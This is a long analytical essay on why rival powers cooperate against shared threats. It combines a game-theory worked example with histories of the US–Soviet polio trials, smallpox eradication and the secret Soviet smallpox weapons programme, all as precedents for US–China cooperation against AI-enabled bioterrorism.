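# Cooperation between rival powers against shared threats, from smallpox eradication to AI-enabled bioterrorism

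## Why rivals cooperate against a shared threat

Since the 1950s, states that were arming against each other have sometimes cooperated against a danger to both. American and Soviet doctors, vaccine and money helped eradicate smallpox in the 1970s. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to protect nuclear material from theft. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now conclude from episodes like these that the United States and China can remain rivals and still cooperate against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

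Analysts disagree over whether a common danger is enough to make rivals cooperate. Daniel Castro, in *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), cites American–Soviet work on nuclear safety as a precedent and lists AI models that help to design biological threats among the dangers neither China nor the United States can manage alone. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, goes further in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), arguing that "a shared perception of threat may be sufficient" to bring the two countries into talks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later agreed, in September 2026, to hold an official dialogue on AI, as Yang reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026). In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis agrees that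 rivals must first see the same threat, but he treats this as one condition among several and calls the demand for an international agreement premature.

Rival powers are states that treat each other as military competitors and plan for conflict. Allies who quarrel over trade do not count. Some of the dangers rivals share, such as smallpox epidemics, are natural threats, which people do not create. Others, such as the theft of nuclear material, are non-state threats, which come from terrorists, pirates, criminals or other groups that no government directs. The difference matters because terrorists, unlike a virus, may look for the country with the weakest security.

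When rival governments will not talk officially, they often rely on Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. Researchers at Princeton University, following Joseph Montville, describe it as a way to explore solutions without "formal negotiation or bargaining for advantage". According to the United States Institute of Peace, the absence of serving officials helps because participants need not defend their government's position, and what they learn can reach policymakers later. Serving officials do attend a related form, Track 1.5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, cites as an example a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019. The drawback of Track II is that its participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

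### Weakest links

Protection from an epidemic is what economists call a public good. One country can benefit from it without leaving less for the others, and nobody can shut a country out. Every country is therefore tempted to let others pay, and there is no world government to make it contribute. The strength of that temptation depends on how the good is produced. The economist Scott Barrett distinguished three ways in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), and he organized his book *Why Cooperate?* around them.

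Some goods need only a single best effort. American researchers worked out how to make polio vaccines, and the whole world could then use the knowledge. Other goods, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, depend on the total effort, because a tonne has the same effect on the climate whichever country emits it. A weakest-link good depends on whoever does least. Barrett's clearest example is disease eradication, which one country can prevent by failing to eliminate the disease at home.

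The best reason to expect rival states to cooperate is that neither can secure a weakest-link good alone, because no amount of spending at home will make up for a gap on the other side. By contrast, a state can develop a vaccine without its rival's help, and it can also cut emissions alone, though less effectively.

Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, since a pathogen that escapes in one country endangers all the rest. He expects countries to do too little prevention, because each gets only a fraction of the global benefit of its own precautions and cannot rely on others to take theirs. Each will tend instead to spend on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccine. The classification fits contagious germs best. Anthrax, which does not normally pass from person to person, would mostly harm the country under attack. The weakest-link logic also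 applies to the trade in made-to-order DNA. As ChinaTalk's *US-China Biorisk Cooperation* points out, a single supplier who ships without checking can defeat everyone else's checks.

### A worked example

Suppose two rivals are only as safe as the weaker side's defences, and a biological attack would cost each of them 100. The chance of an attack is 10% a year if either side leaves a gap in its defences, and 1% if both close their gaps. Closing a gap costs 4 a year. Each side's expected yearly loss is the chance of an attack times 100, plus whatever it spends on closing its gap.

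| | Rival closes its gap | Rival leaves its gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Side closes its gap** | 5 (rival loses 5) | 14 (rival loses 10) |
| **Side leaves its gap** | 10 (rival loses 14) | 10 (rival loses 10) |

If the rival closes its gap, a side loses 1 + 4 = 5 by closing its own and 10 by leaving it open, so it closes. If the rival leaves its gap open, the side loses 10 + 4 = 14 by closing its own and 10 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. It is therefore stable for both gaps to be closed or for both to be open, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Each side loses twice as much when both are open, but that outcome can last indefinitely.

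Which outcome the rivals reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability one side assigns to its rival closing the gap. If that side closes the gap, its expected loss is 5*p* + 14(1 − *p*), or 14 − 9*p*. If it leaves the gap open, it loses 10 whatever the rival does. Closing therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 4/9, or about 44%. So neither side has to like the other, or even think cooperation more likely than not, to have reason to close the gap.

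That confidence can disappear for reasons unrelated to disease. *Trump-Xi Summit* (Nathan Paxton, NTI, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's finding that leaders generally assume the worst of each other and that suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others. A quarrel over AI could therefore push *p* below 4/9 even if no laboratory had become less safe.

The example is a coordination game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does. Barrett distinguishes the two in eradication by asking whether the last country with the disease would gain from eliminating it once every other country has. If it would, countries need only coordinate, but if it would not, someone has to enforce the bargain. He concludes that coordination should have sufficed for smallpox because the savings far exceeded the cost, although some poor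 countries could not do their share without help.

The answer also affects what sort of agreement is worth seeking. ChinaTalk distinguishes "contingent" cooperation, where a side that keeps its word loses out if the other cheats, from "demonstrated" cooperation, where each side does something it wants to do anyway and lets the other see it. Demonstration helps in the worked example, because seeing a rival close its gap raises *p*, but it would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where the other side would still cheat.

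The conclusion depends heavily on three of the assumptions. The first is that closing one gap alone achieves nothing. If a single closure cut the yearly chance from 10% to 5.5%, a side acting alone would lose 9.5 instead of 10, and both would act without waiting for the other. The second is that both sides can afford the 4. If one cannot, the other can pay for both and lose 1 + 8 = 9, which is still less than 10. The United States paid for locks and fences in Russia for roughly this reason. The third is that only two countries matter. Yang observes that nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states and sit in known places, and that most AI risk does not. If a third country left its own gap open, the first two could have spent their money for nothing.

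### Relative gains and secrets

The example so far assumes that each side cares only about its own losses. Rival powers also care about who gains more from a deal, because a partner may later become an enemy. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. The example can include this concern if each side counts every unit its rival loses as a gain of *w* units. At *w* = 0, a side does not care how its rival fares, while at *w* = 1 it would accept losing one unit to make its rival lose one.

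If both sides close their gaps, each loses 5 but values its rival's loss at 5*w*. If one side leaves its gap open while the rival closes, it loses 10, but the rival loses 14, which is worth 14*w* to it. Cheating is the better choice when 14*w* − 10 exceeds 5*w* − 5, so mutual closing fails when *w* is above 5/9. Between *w* = 5/9 and *w* = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side closes its gap even though both would prefer that both did.

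Smaller values of *w* also make cooperation harder. The confidence a side needs before it closes rises to 4/(9(1 − *w*)), so at *w* = 1/3 it must think its rival is two-thirds likely to close. Offers to pay the rival's bill fail at even lower values of *w*. Paying cuts the payer's loss from 10 to 9 but the rival's from 10 to 1, and a payer with *w* above 1/9 will not accept that.

Cooperation can also give away secrets. To convince a rival that it has closed a gap, a side may have to open its laboratories or reveal how it detects smugglers, and the rival's spies will learn from what they see. Let the expected yearly cost of such leaks be *L* for each side that closes. With *w* at zero, mutual closing now costs 5 + *L*, against 10 for staying out, and cooperation ends once *L* exceeds 5, a twentieth of what an attack would cost. A fairly modest leak can outweigh a catastrophe here because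 the catastrophe is improbable. Because the two problems add up, mutual closing fails when 9*w* + *L* is greater than 5, so a side with *w* = 1/3 can tolerate a leak of no more than 2.

Political scientists argued for years about how much states care about relative gains. Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that because no higher authority protects them, states will turn down a deal that benefits both sides if it benefits the other more. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal replied that relative gains do impede cooperation between two states, but showed that they matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell derived the concern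 from the constraints that states face rather than from their tastes. States have reason to worry when a partner could use its larger gain to attack, but the gain is harmless if war would be too destructive to be a real option.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Snidal and Powell, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had ignored other reasons for a state to be sensitive to relative gains. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), Miller notes that although the simplest games show that cooperation is beneficial in the long run, they give no grounds for dismissing the realist worry.

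The worked example supports Snidal on one point, since it starts as a coordination game and remains one despite considerable rivalry. His argument that rivalry matters less among many states is harder to apply. The United States and China are close to a two-state case in advanced AI, and adding countries creates other problems. Lewis thinks every additional participant makes agreement harder, and with a weakest-link good every additional country is another possible gap. Powell's account is probably the most useful for comparing cases, because on his view *w* should vary with the prospect of war. It should have been low between the United States and a severely weakened Russia in 1992, and it should be higher between the United States and China as they prepare for a possible war over Taiwan.

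There are now signs on both sides of a suspicion that the other would use AI safety talks to hold its rival back. Lewis warns that China may enter negotiations to hamper American progress, and he recalls that in conventional arms talks it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports a warning from a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Both fears concern limits on AI itself. ChinaTalk recommends checks on DNA orders partly because the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, so the checks do little to slow either country's AI developers.

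### What a list of successes cannot show

Historical arguments about why rivals cooperate usually draw on successes. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from a Washington think tank seeking models for US–China collaboration, attributes that success to the World Health Organization (WHO) acting as go-between, each superpower's self-interest, and health experts' relative independence from politics. These may well be the right three factors, but one success cannot establish that, because the same conditions might also have been present where cooperation failed. The study counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. The WHO also ran the malaria campaign, with strong American support, but it failed because it could not overcome the mosquitoes.

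Observers disagree about why smallpox eradication succeeded. According to CSIS, the superpowers could not have acted on their impulses without the WHO. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article that urged joint US–Chinese action on COVID-19, holds that the WHO's leadership opposed the campaign and that the two superpowers made it succeed. These accounts have opposite implications for whether diplomats today should work through an international organisation or bypass it. Luck also played a part. Barrett quotes the campaign's historians, who thought the gap between success and failure "a narrow one", and adds that the greatest successes in supplying global public goods so far were relatively easy. The successes available to study may therefore mostly involve easier problems.

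The nuclear precedent has a different weakness, in that its success is measured by what did not happen. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote nearly 25 years after the Soviet collapse that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex had come true. His *Epilogue* to the history *Doomed to Cooperate* reports minimal loss of nuclear material and no stolen weapons, and calls the laboratories' cooperation a critical contribution. But the record would look the same if few thieves had tried, or if Russian guards had stopped them without help. Only the details of what the joint teams found and repaired can distinguish between these explanations.

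A shared threat cannot explain why some cooperation between rivals worked and some did not, because the threat was present in both kinds of case. After 2001 the United States and China both feared terrorism, but their cooperation against it broke down over Xinjiang. American and Russian nuclear specialists stopped working together while there was still material to guard. The Soviet Union gave away hundreds of millions of doses of smallpox vaccine while its military scientists were turning the virus into a weapon.

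## 1955 to 1980: polio vaccine trials and the eradication of smallpox

### An American vaccine and Soviet children

American and Soviet scientists worked together against polio, a viral disease that can paralyse a child within hours, before their governments took up smallpox. In 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, an injection of killed virus. His rival Albert Sabin, of the University of Cincinnati, was developing a vaccine from live but weakened virus, which people could swallow on a lump of sugar. Sabin expected it to protect for life and to pass from vaccinated children to the people around them. He needed millions of subjects to prove this. Scientific American's *Revealed* explains that the spread of Salk's vaccine had left too few unvaccinated Americans.

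An accident in 1955 made another American trial even less likely. Faulty batches of the Salk vaccine, which investigators linked to a single manufacturer, killed 11 people and paralysed more than 200. According to Franklin's *A Cold War vaccine*, the foundation that had sponsored Salk's trial was then less interested in sponsoring one for Sabin.

The Soviet Union had many unvaccinated children and a growing polio epidemic. Cases rose from 0.54 per 100,000 people in 1929 to 8.7 in 1955. Stalin's government had denied the problem, but after his death in 1953 his successors told Soviet scientists to look for help abroad. In January 1956 Mikhail Chumakov, the head of a new polio institute in Moscow, toured American laboratories with three colleagues. US officials made them cross the country by train, and they needed special permission to visit Salk in Pittsburgh, a city closed to Soviet citizens.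 They most wanted to see Salk, but Chumakov befriended Sabin and invited him to Moscow.

The State Department let Sabin travel in June 1956, after the FBI had interrogated him twice. He then asked to send samples of his virus to Soviet laboratories. According to the Science History Institute, the Defense Department warned that the samples could be turned into biological weapons, but the State Department approved the shipment.

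The Soviet Health Ministry let Chumakov try the vaccine on 20,000 children but opposed a larger trial because it already had Salk's. Chumakov's son Konstantin says his father picked up a Kremlin telephone reserved for the most senior leaders and called Anastas Mikoyan, the Politburo member responsible for public health. Mikoyan asked whether the vaccine was good and safe, then told him to go ahead. The story rests on what Chumakov told his family, but Scientific American reported that others who knew the men found it believable.

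At least 10 million Soviet children received Sabin's polio vaccine in 1959. By the end of 1960, about 77 million people under 20 in the Soviet Union and 23 million people in Eastern Europe had received it. The organisers used no placebo or control group, and many Western scientists distrusted the results. A friend of Sabin's therefore persuaded the WHO to send Dorothy Horstmann, a Yale virologist, who spent six weeks visiting Soviet laboratories in 1959. She found high standards and wrote that the vaccine "may have played a significant role" in the fall in cases. The Science History Institute considers her report rather noncommittal, but Franklin credits it with convincing researchers that the Soviet claims were legitimate. The United States approved manufacture of the vaccine in August 1960.

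No treaty governed this cooperation. Sabin had the virus strains, and Chumakov had the backing of a state that could bring large numbers of children to clinics to test them. An outside examiner assessed whether the vaccine worked, the one question on which Americans would otherwise have had to take the Soviets' word. Personal trust also helped. When a Soviet rival claimed that Chumakov had weakened the vaccine by putting it in sweets, Chumakov sent samples to Sabin and the US National Institutes of Health, which confirmed their potency.

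The two countries kept competing for credit. In July 1959 the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* published an article that attributed the vaccine to a Soviet virologist and mocked American capitalism. Chumakov disowned the article through the state news agency. During the 1960s the Soviet Union became the largest producer of Sabin's vaccine and promoted it abroad as "the communist vaccine".

### Zhdanov's proposal

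During his 1956 visit, Sabin had arranged the shipment of his samples with Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister. In May 1958 Zhdanov went to Minneapolis for the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting at which member states govern the WHO. The Soviet Union had boycotted the organisation for most of the previous decade. Zhdanov proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide within ten years. He began his proposal with a letter in which Thomas Jefferson had told Edward Jenner, the discoverer of the vaccine, that future nations would know smallpox only from history.

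The WHO's first director-general had already suggested the idea in 1953, but the assembly rejected it as unrealistic two years later, when the Soviet Union was absent. This history comes from *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), the WHO's official account of the campaign, by Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues. It is the best source for most of the figures, although several of its authors had run the campaign and were in effect judging their own work.

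Zhdanov's first motive was imported smallpox. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease by 1936, but travellers kept bringing it back from Afghanistan and Iran. Later writers, including CSIS, speak of hundreds of imported cases a year, but Fenner and colleagues give a recorded total of 537 for 1950 to 1957, or about 67 a year. The cases were therefore a fairly small burden. Vaccinating the entire population indefinitely to keep them from spreading cost more, and Zhdanov argued that a single global campaign would be cheaper.

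Prestige also mattered. Lenin had made vaccination compulsory in 1919, and Soviet leaders treated the elimination of smallpox as proof of what their system could do. The proposal also challenged American influence. The American-backed malaria campaign that the WHO began in 1955 had no role for Soviet experts. In *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), the historian Erez Manela interprets the smallpox plan as a Soviet move to take the initiative in international health.

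American delegates said little in reply. The assembly approved the plan unanimously in 1959 but allocated no special funds. The director-general estimated that vaccinating the 977 million people in infected areas would cost nearly $98 million, at ten cents each. The smallpox budget for 1960 was $190,640, about 0.2% of that. For the next several years, the entire staff consisted of one medical officer in Geneva and four in the field. American officials thought that if the Soviets wanted to cooperate on health, they could support the malaria programme. At each year's assembly, Soviet delegates complained that the smallpox programme was being neglected.

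Between 1961 and 1966, the Soviet Union gave about 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine directly to Afghanistan, Burma, India and other countries, according to Fenner and colleagues' chapter on the vaccine. In roughly the same years, it delivered only the 25 million doses it had promised the WHO in 1958.

### Johnson's change of mind

By the early 1960s the malaria campaign was failing. It relied on killing mosquitoes with the insecticide DDT, and the mosquitoes became more resistant as the campaign used more of it. Smallpox was a far easier target because the virus lived only in people, almost everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, and a reliable vaccine already existed. When an official of the US Public Health Service asked American specialists in 1962 which disease to eradicate, several named smallpox.

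Their advice had no effect on policy until 1965. The Vietnam War was damaging the American reputation in developing countries, and President Lyndon Johnson's officials were looking for ways to show that the United States believed in international cooperation. The United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year, and the WHO had chosen smallpox as the theme of World Health Day that April. A health department official suggested that Johnson mark the day with a statement. On 18 May Johnson announced that the United States would work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975". The promise was cheap and uncontroversial, and it did not commit any particular sum.

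Johnson's officials justified such programmes differently at home. One told Americans that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty". The same policy could appeal to people who wanted to win the Cold War as well as those who wanted to move beyond it. The Science History Institute gives more weight to smallpox scares inside the United States, including a boy who arrived from Brazil with the disease and a woman from Ghana who turned out not to have it. But it dates the American reversal to 1966, a year after Johnson made his promise.

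Smallpox eradication still lacked money, and the WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, was in no hurry to find it. Candau, a malaria specialist, feared that a second failed eradication campaign would ruin the organisation's credibility. In 1966 he asked the assembly for $2.4 million a year for smallpox, as part of an unusually large budget increase. When rich countries objected, he offered to cut the smallpox money. Manela thinks he was telling the Americans that if they wanted eradication, they should pay for it.

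Even after Johnson's promise, the campaign depended for its budget on the votes of developing countries, which defeated French and American proposals for a smaller sum. The full budget reached the required two-thirds by a handful of votes, the narrowest margin in WHO history. WHO officials insisted that an American lead the campaign, and in autumn 1966 D. A. Henderson, an epidemiologist from the US government's Communicable Disease Center (CDC) in Atlanta, moved to Geneva. The CDC continued to pay his salary.

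### How the campaign worked

The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme began on 1 January 1967. Smallpox was then permanently present in 31 countries and territories with a combined population of more than a billion. Between 10 and 15 million people caught it each year, and probably 1.5 to 2 million of them died.

Henderson's unit first had to make sure that the vaccine worked. Ordinary liquid vaccine lost its strength within days unless kept cold. Freeze-dried vaccine, a powder that vaccinators mixed with liquid before use, stayed potent for more than a month in tropical heat. But much of what laboratories called freeze-dried vaccine was poor. Isao Arita, a Japanese doctor in the unit, wrote to 77 laboratories in 1967, and 59 replied. Only 31 reported that all three of their latest batches met the WHO's standard for strength, and only 16 reported that all three had kept their strength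 after four weeks at 37°C. Even these figures may have been too high, because the laboratories tested their own vaccine.

The WHO responded by having two reference laboratories test vaccine for the programme. In 1968 it brought experienced producers together to write a standard manual, and it sent consultants to help laboratories in the infected countries. By 1971 these countries were making about 250 million doses a year, and all the vaccine in use met the standard except in Brazil.

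The bifurcated needle, introduced in 1968, has two prongs, and vaccinators used it to prick the skin several times. A vial of vaccine that had served 20 to 25 people by the old scratching methods now served four or five times as many. This saving was important because vaccine was always scarce, and some countries at times had only a week or two's supply. The needles cost $5 per thousand and could be sterilised and reused. A villager could learn the technique in 10 to 15 minutes.

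The original strategy had two parts. National teams would vaccinate at least 80% of people in every area, while a reporting system found the remaining cases. Health officials were familiar with mass vaccination, but it could not eradicate smallpox alone. India had 513 million people in 1967, so vaccinating 80% of them would still have left about 100 million unprotected. Henderson therefore increasingly emphasized the second part, which became known as surveillance and containment. Clinics reported cases every week. A team then visited each outbreak, isolated the patients, traced the source of infection and vaccinated the patients' contacts and neighbors.

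Containment worked because smallpox spread slowly. Only people with a rash were infectious, mainly to those in close contact with them, and 10 to 14 days passed between one set of cases and the next. A team that arrived quickly could protect most of the people the virus would otherwise have reached. With the shift to containment, managers also began in 1967 to judge success by the number of cases instead of the number of vaccinations.

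The first strong evidence for containment came from western and central Africa, where the United States supplied nearly all the outside help. Within two years 17 of the 21 countries there were free of smallpox, and the last cases appeared in 1970. It is hard to say how much containment contributed to the success elsewhere. Fenner and colleagues report that smallpox fell sharply in eastern and southern Africa even where the programmes were unsatisfactory, and they attribute the fall to good vaccine and the new needle.

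Smallpox was much harder to eradicate in South Asia. Refugees carried it back into Bangladesh after the country's war of independence, and in September 1973 the disease was still endemic there and in India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Until 1974, vaccination around an outbreak was often "fairly perfunctory". Tens of thousands of health workers then joined organised searches for cases, and some used force. Manela describes vaccinators breaking into an Indian tribal leader's house at night and subduing him after a violent struggle, but he considers physical force not typical and notes that there was no broad movement against vaccination.

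Transmission stopped in Pakistan in 1974 and in the other three Asian countries in 1975. Helicopters and local volunteers helped the teams contain the last Ethiopian outbreak in August 1976, but refugees from the fighting took the virus into Somalia. The last natural case occurred there on 26 October 1977, less than ten months after the ten-year target passed.

Governments wanted more than the word of Henderson's staff that smallpox had gone before they would give up vaccination. Each formerly infected country therefore kept searching for at least two years after its last known case and wrote a report on the evidence. Independent scientists from several countries, some chosen because they were sceptical, then visited to check it. In 1974 Indonesia told its visitors that they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries followed its example. Altogether, 22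 commissions visited 63 countries. A global commission reviewed their findings and certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly endorsed the result in May 1980. Governments accepted inspection on this scale partly because the inspectors were looking for a disease that every host government wanted to be rid of.

### Who gave what

Published accounts put the Soviet contribution at about 300 million, 1.4 billion or 1.7 billion doses of vaccine. All three figures are correct, but they count different donations. The Soviet Union gave about 298 million doses to the WHO between 1967 and 1984, and more than 1.4 billion directly to other countries between 1958 and 1979. Together these make about 1.7 billion, the figure Manela uses. About 700 million of those doses were sent before the intensified programme began, so the Soviet contribution to the programme was probably a little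 under 1 billion.

Manela compares the 1.7 billion doses with roughly 2 billion used worldwide, but the second figure closely matches the donated vaccine alone and appears to leave out the large amounts that infected countries made themselves. The Soviet Union therefore supplied about four-fifths of the donated vaccine but a smaller share of all the vaccine used. The United States gave 190 million doses directly, mostly in western and central Africa, and only 2.4 million through the WHO.

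Estimates of the programme's cost also differ. Fenner and colleagues put international spending from 1967 to 1979 at about $98 million. The infected countries spent perhaps another $200 million, for a total of roughly $300 million, or $23 million a year.

| Source of international support | Recorded value, 1967–79 | Main form |
|---|---|---|
| WHO regular budget | $33.6 million | Staff, supplies and local running costs |
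| United States | $25.0 million | Direct aid, mostly to western and central Africa |
| Sweden | $15.7 million | Cash, mostly for India and Bangladesh |
| Soviet Union | $8.8 million | Vaccine |
| All others | $17.5 million | Cash, vaccine and supplies |

The amounts add up to slightly more than $98 million because they include gifts that the programme had not spent by 1979. They leave out WHO dues, of which the United States paid the most, and gifts from before 1967. Either omission may explain why CSIS gives a higher figure for American spending, $32 million. CSIS also counts $28 million from 40 countries other than the two superpowers, which is more than the United States gave directly.

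The Soviet Union's recorded contribution of $8.8 million is misleadingly low. It works out at about $9 per thousand doses given during the programme. Donors set their own prices for the vaccine they gave, and the average was $17 per thousand doses, while producing it in an industrialised country cost $30 to $40. At that cost, the Soviet doses would have been worth roughly $28 million to $38 million, as much as the American contribution or more. Soviet laboratories may have produced the vaccine more cheaply, but the recorded values are a poor guide to which superpower did more.

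The United States quickly recovered its $25 million contribution to smallpox eradication, though estimates of how quickly vary. Fenner and colleagues cite a study that put the cost of smallpox precautions in the United States at $150 million in 1968, including $93 million for vaccinations and $42 million for lost work. They also repeat a claim that the country saves the amount of its contribution every 26 days. At 1968 costs, recovering the money would have taken about two months, so the 26-day figure implies that the annual cost had since risen to some $350 million. CSIS gives a much lower figure of $15 million to $20 million a year, which presumably leaves out much of what the 1968 study counted. Even at that rate, the United States would have recovered its money in less than two years.

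Despite such returns, the campaign was always short of money. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox, Henderson warned a colleague that he could not fund the work there beyond April or May. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, had decided not to support another eradication campaign after its disappointment with malaria. Staff had to appeal personally, and often repeatedly, for each contribution. Barrett's view that countries needed only to coordinate on smallpox is correct about their incentive to eliminate the disease at home, but not about their incentive to pay for the work in other countries, because every government gained from eradication whether or not it had contributed.

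### Henderson and the Soviets

Soviet officials objected when Henderson got the job, saying that a Soviet should lead eradication because they had proposed it. Henderson was nervous, then, when he asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation to the assembly, to keep supplying vaccine. Venediktov replied that the Soviets had "checked you out" and judged him an honest scientist who wanted only to eradicate smallpox. He could promise vaccine for only one year at a time, but said that once a quota was in the Soviet plan, factories would probably meet it every year.

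Some of the Soviet vaccine was ineffective, but a public complaint might have humiliated the campaign's largest vaccine supplier. Henderson raised the problem privately with his Soviet counterparts and worked with them on quality controls. In a confidential 1968 memorandum, he told WHO colleagues to resolve such matters "quietly and effectively". When the WHO accepted the first Soviet and Cuban gifts in 1958, Milton Siegel, an American WHO official, had drafted a clause requiring all donated vaccine to be of acceptable quality. This probably made Henderson's conversations with the Soviets easier, because he could insist on a standard that applied to every donor.

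The Soviets also wanted more of their own people in the programme. Henderson went to Moscow to help choose them, so that he could meet the demand and still turn down unsuitable candidates. Soviet doctors held one of the few medical posts in his Geneva unit for nearly the whole campaign, and in 1976 Ivan Ladnyi, also a Soviet official, became the WHO assistant director-general responsible for it. The unit sent specimens from suspected patients to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow in alternate weeks. Fenner and colleagues explain that this was done to avoid overloading either laboratory, but it also gave both countries a part in confirming where smallpox remained.

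Henderson took care to credit the Soviet Union publicly with starting the programme. He briefed the American and Soviet delegations before each assembly and used them to embarrass countries that were falling behind. American and Soviet diplomats in infected countries also pressed uncooperative health officials. By his account, Cold War politics caused only one failure, which concerned a motto. His staff had adopted "the final inch", a phrase from the dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, for the search for the last cases, and Ladnyi insisted on keeping it out of the final report.

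Manela, who worked in the archives, thinks Henderson exaggerated how smoothly things went and describes a relationship that was "more fraught and fragile". The surviving documents nevertheless support Henderson's method of keeping disputes private and giving the Soviets public credit, neither of which deprived the campaign of anything it needed.

### Why the rivals cooperated

CSIS lists the WHO, national self-interest and independent experts as three factors, while Manela emphasises the paradox that the superpowers' interest in the Third World, which arose from their competition for influence there, helped to produce what he calls arguably their most successful collaboration. The two accounts overlap, since CSIS cites Manela and also calls the Cold War a major driver of the campaign. They differ over whether diplomats should see rivalry mainly as an obstacle to cooperation or as one of its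 causes.

Zhdanov's plan became official WHO policy in 1959, but the United States did almost nothing to support it until 1965. Conditions already present between 1959 and 1965 cannot by themselves explain the change.

The WHO was one of those conditions, but for much of the time it was also an obstacle. Candau doubted the programme, and the organisation's regional offices often preferred to spend money on basic health services. About 70% of the American money and more than four-fifths of the Soviet vaccine bypassed the WHO and went directly to the countries that used them. The WHO was much harder to replace in setting standards, coordinating national campaigns and sending inspectors whom every government would admit. It could also take credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. In an interview with the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2008), Henderson said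 that no single country could have run the programme. His claim is convincing for a campaign in dozens of countries, but Sabin and Chumakov had managed without an international organisation to host their work, and the WHO helped them mainly by sending Horstmann.

National interest does not explain the timing either. The United States was already paying for vaccination and border checks while it ignored Zhdanov, and eradication would have saved it money in 1959 just as it did later. These savings made joining easier to justify and help explain why neither superpower withdrew, but they did not make American officials act while they still had a programme of their own to promote.

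The freedom given to experts is a better-supported explanation for the cooperation, but it applies only after leaders had approved the work. American specialists had settled on smallpox by about 1962 but could not persuade the government to act until Johnson's staff needed an announcement. The scientists in the polio trials also depended on the State Department and on Mikoyan. Once leaders had approved the work, they paid it little attention, and officials such as Henderson and Venediktov could settle disputes that might have become matters of national honour. The CDC's director could even divert staff and money to Bangladesh with few questions asked. Leaders probably allowed this freedom because the sums were small and the programme gave them little leverage over other governments. Experts working on something of military value could not expect the same freedom.

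Rivalry also existed before 1965, but at first it led the Americans to neglect the smallpox plan, largely because the plan was Soviet. Manela's explanation therefore works only in combination with two events that made rivalry a reason to take part. The failure of the malaria campaign left the United States without a health programme to set against the Soviet one, and the Vietnam War gave Johnson a reason to want one. If DDT had worked better, the Americans might have gone on ignoring smallpox for years.

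With that qualification, Manela explains some facts that CSIS's three factors do not. The Soviet Union gave away about 700 million doses of vaccine before the Americans joined in, which looks more like a bid for influence than a joint effort. American officials defended their own contribution as a weapon against communism. Both superpowers were trying to impress the same governments, which wanted smallpox gone, so their competition helped the campaign. Giving vaccine to India did not make either superpower less safe from the other, so the donations gave them little reason to worry about relative gains, even though the Soviet military was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

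The polio trials began with an epidemic in the Soviet Union and an American scientist who needed test subjects, so competition for the Third World cannot explain them. In both the polio trials and smallpox eradication, each side supplied something different, and the other could check it. Laboratories could test the vaccine and visitors could look for cases, without either government having to reveal anything about its weapons.

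## 1971 to 1994: the secret Soviet smallpox weapons programme

### A treaty without inspectors

While Soviet factories made vaccine for the smallpox campaign, Soviet military scientists were developing the virus as a weapon. This broke no treaty at first, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned using biological weapons in war but not possessing them. The United States also had biological weapons, but President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and his government destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

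In April 1972 the Soviet Union and 77 other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, as well as the weapons to deliver them. A laboratory may therefore keep a deadly virus to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, so an inspector who found the virus would still have to work out why the laboratory had it.

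The convention provided no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Britain's draft had included verification and a ban on weapons research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland summary of Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history of the subject.

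The Soviet government was expanding its programme even as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme had struggled in the late 1960s, partly because the generals preferred nuclear weapons and partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives much of the credit for its revival to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo and wanted money for genetic engineering. In a possibly apocryphal remark, Ovchinnikov said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". CISSM names four scientists behind a 1971 memorandum that put the case to the party's Central Committee, including Zhdanov, who had proposed smallpox eradication in 1958.

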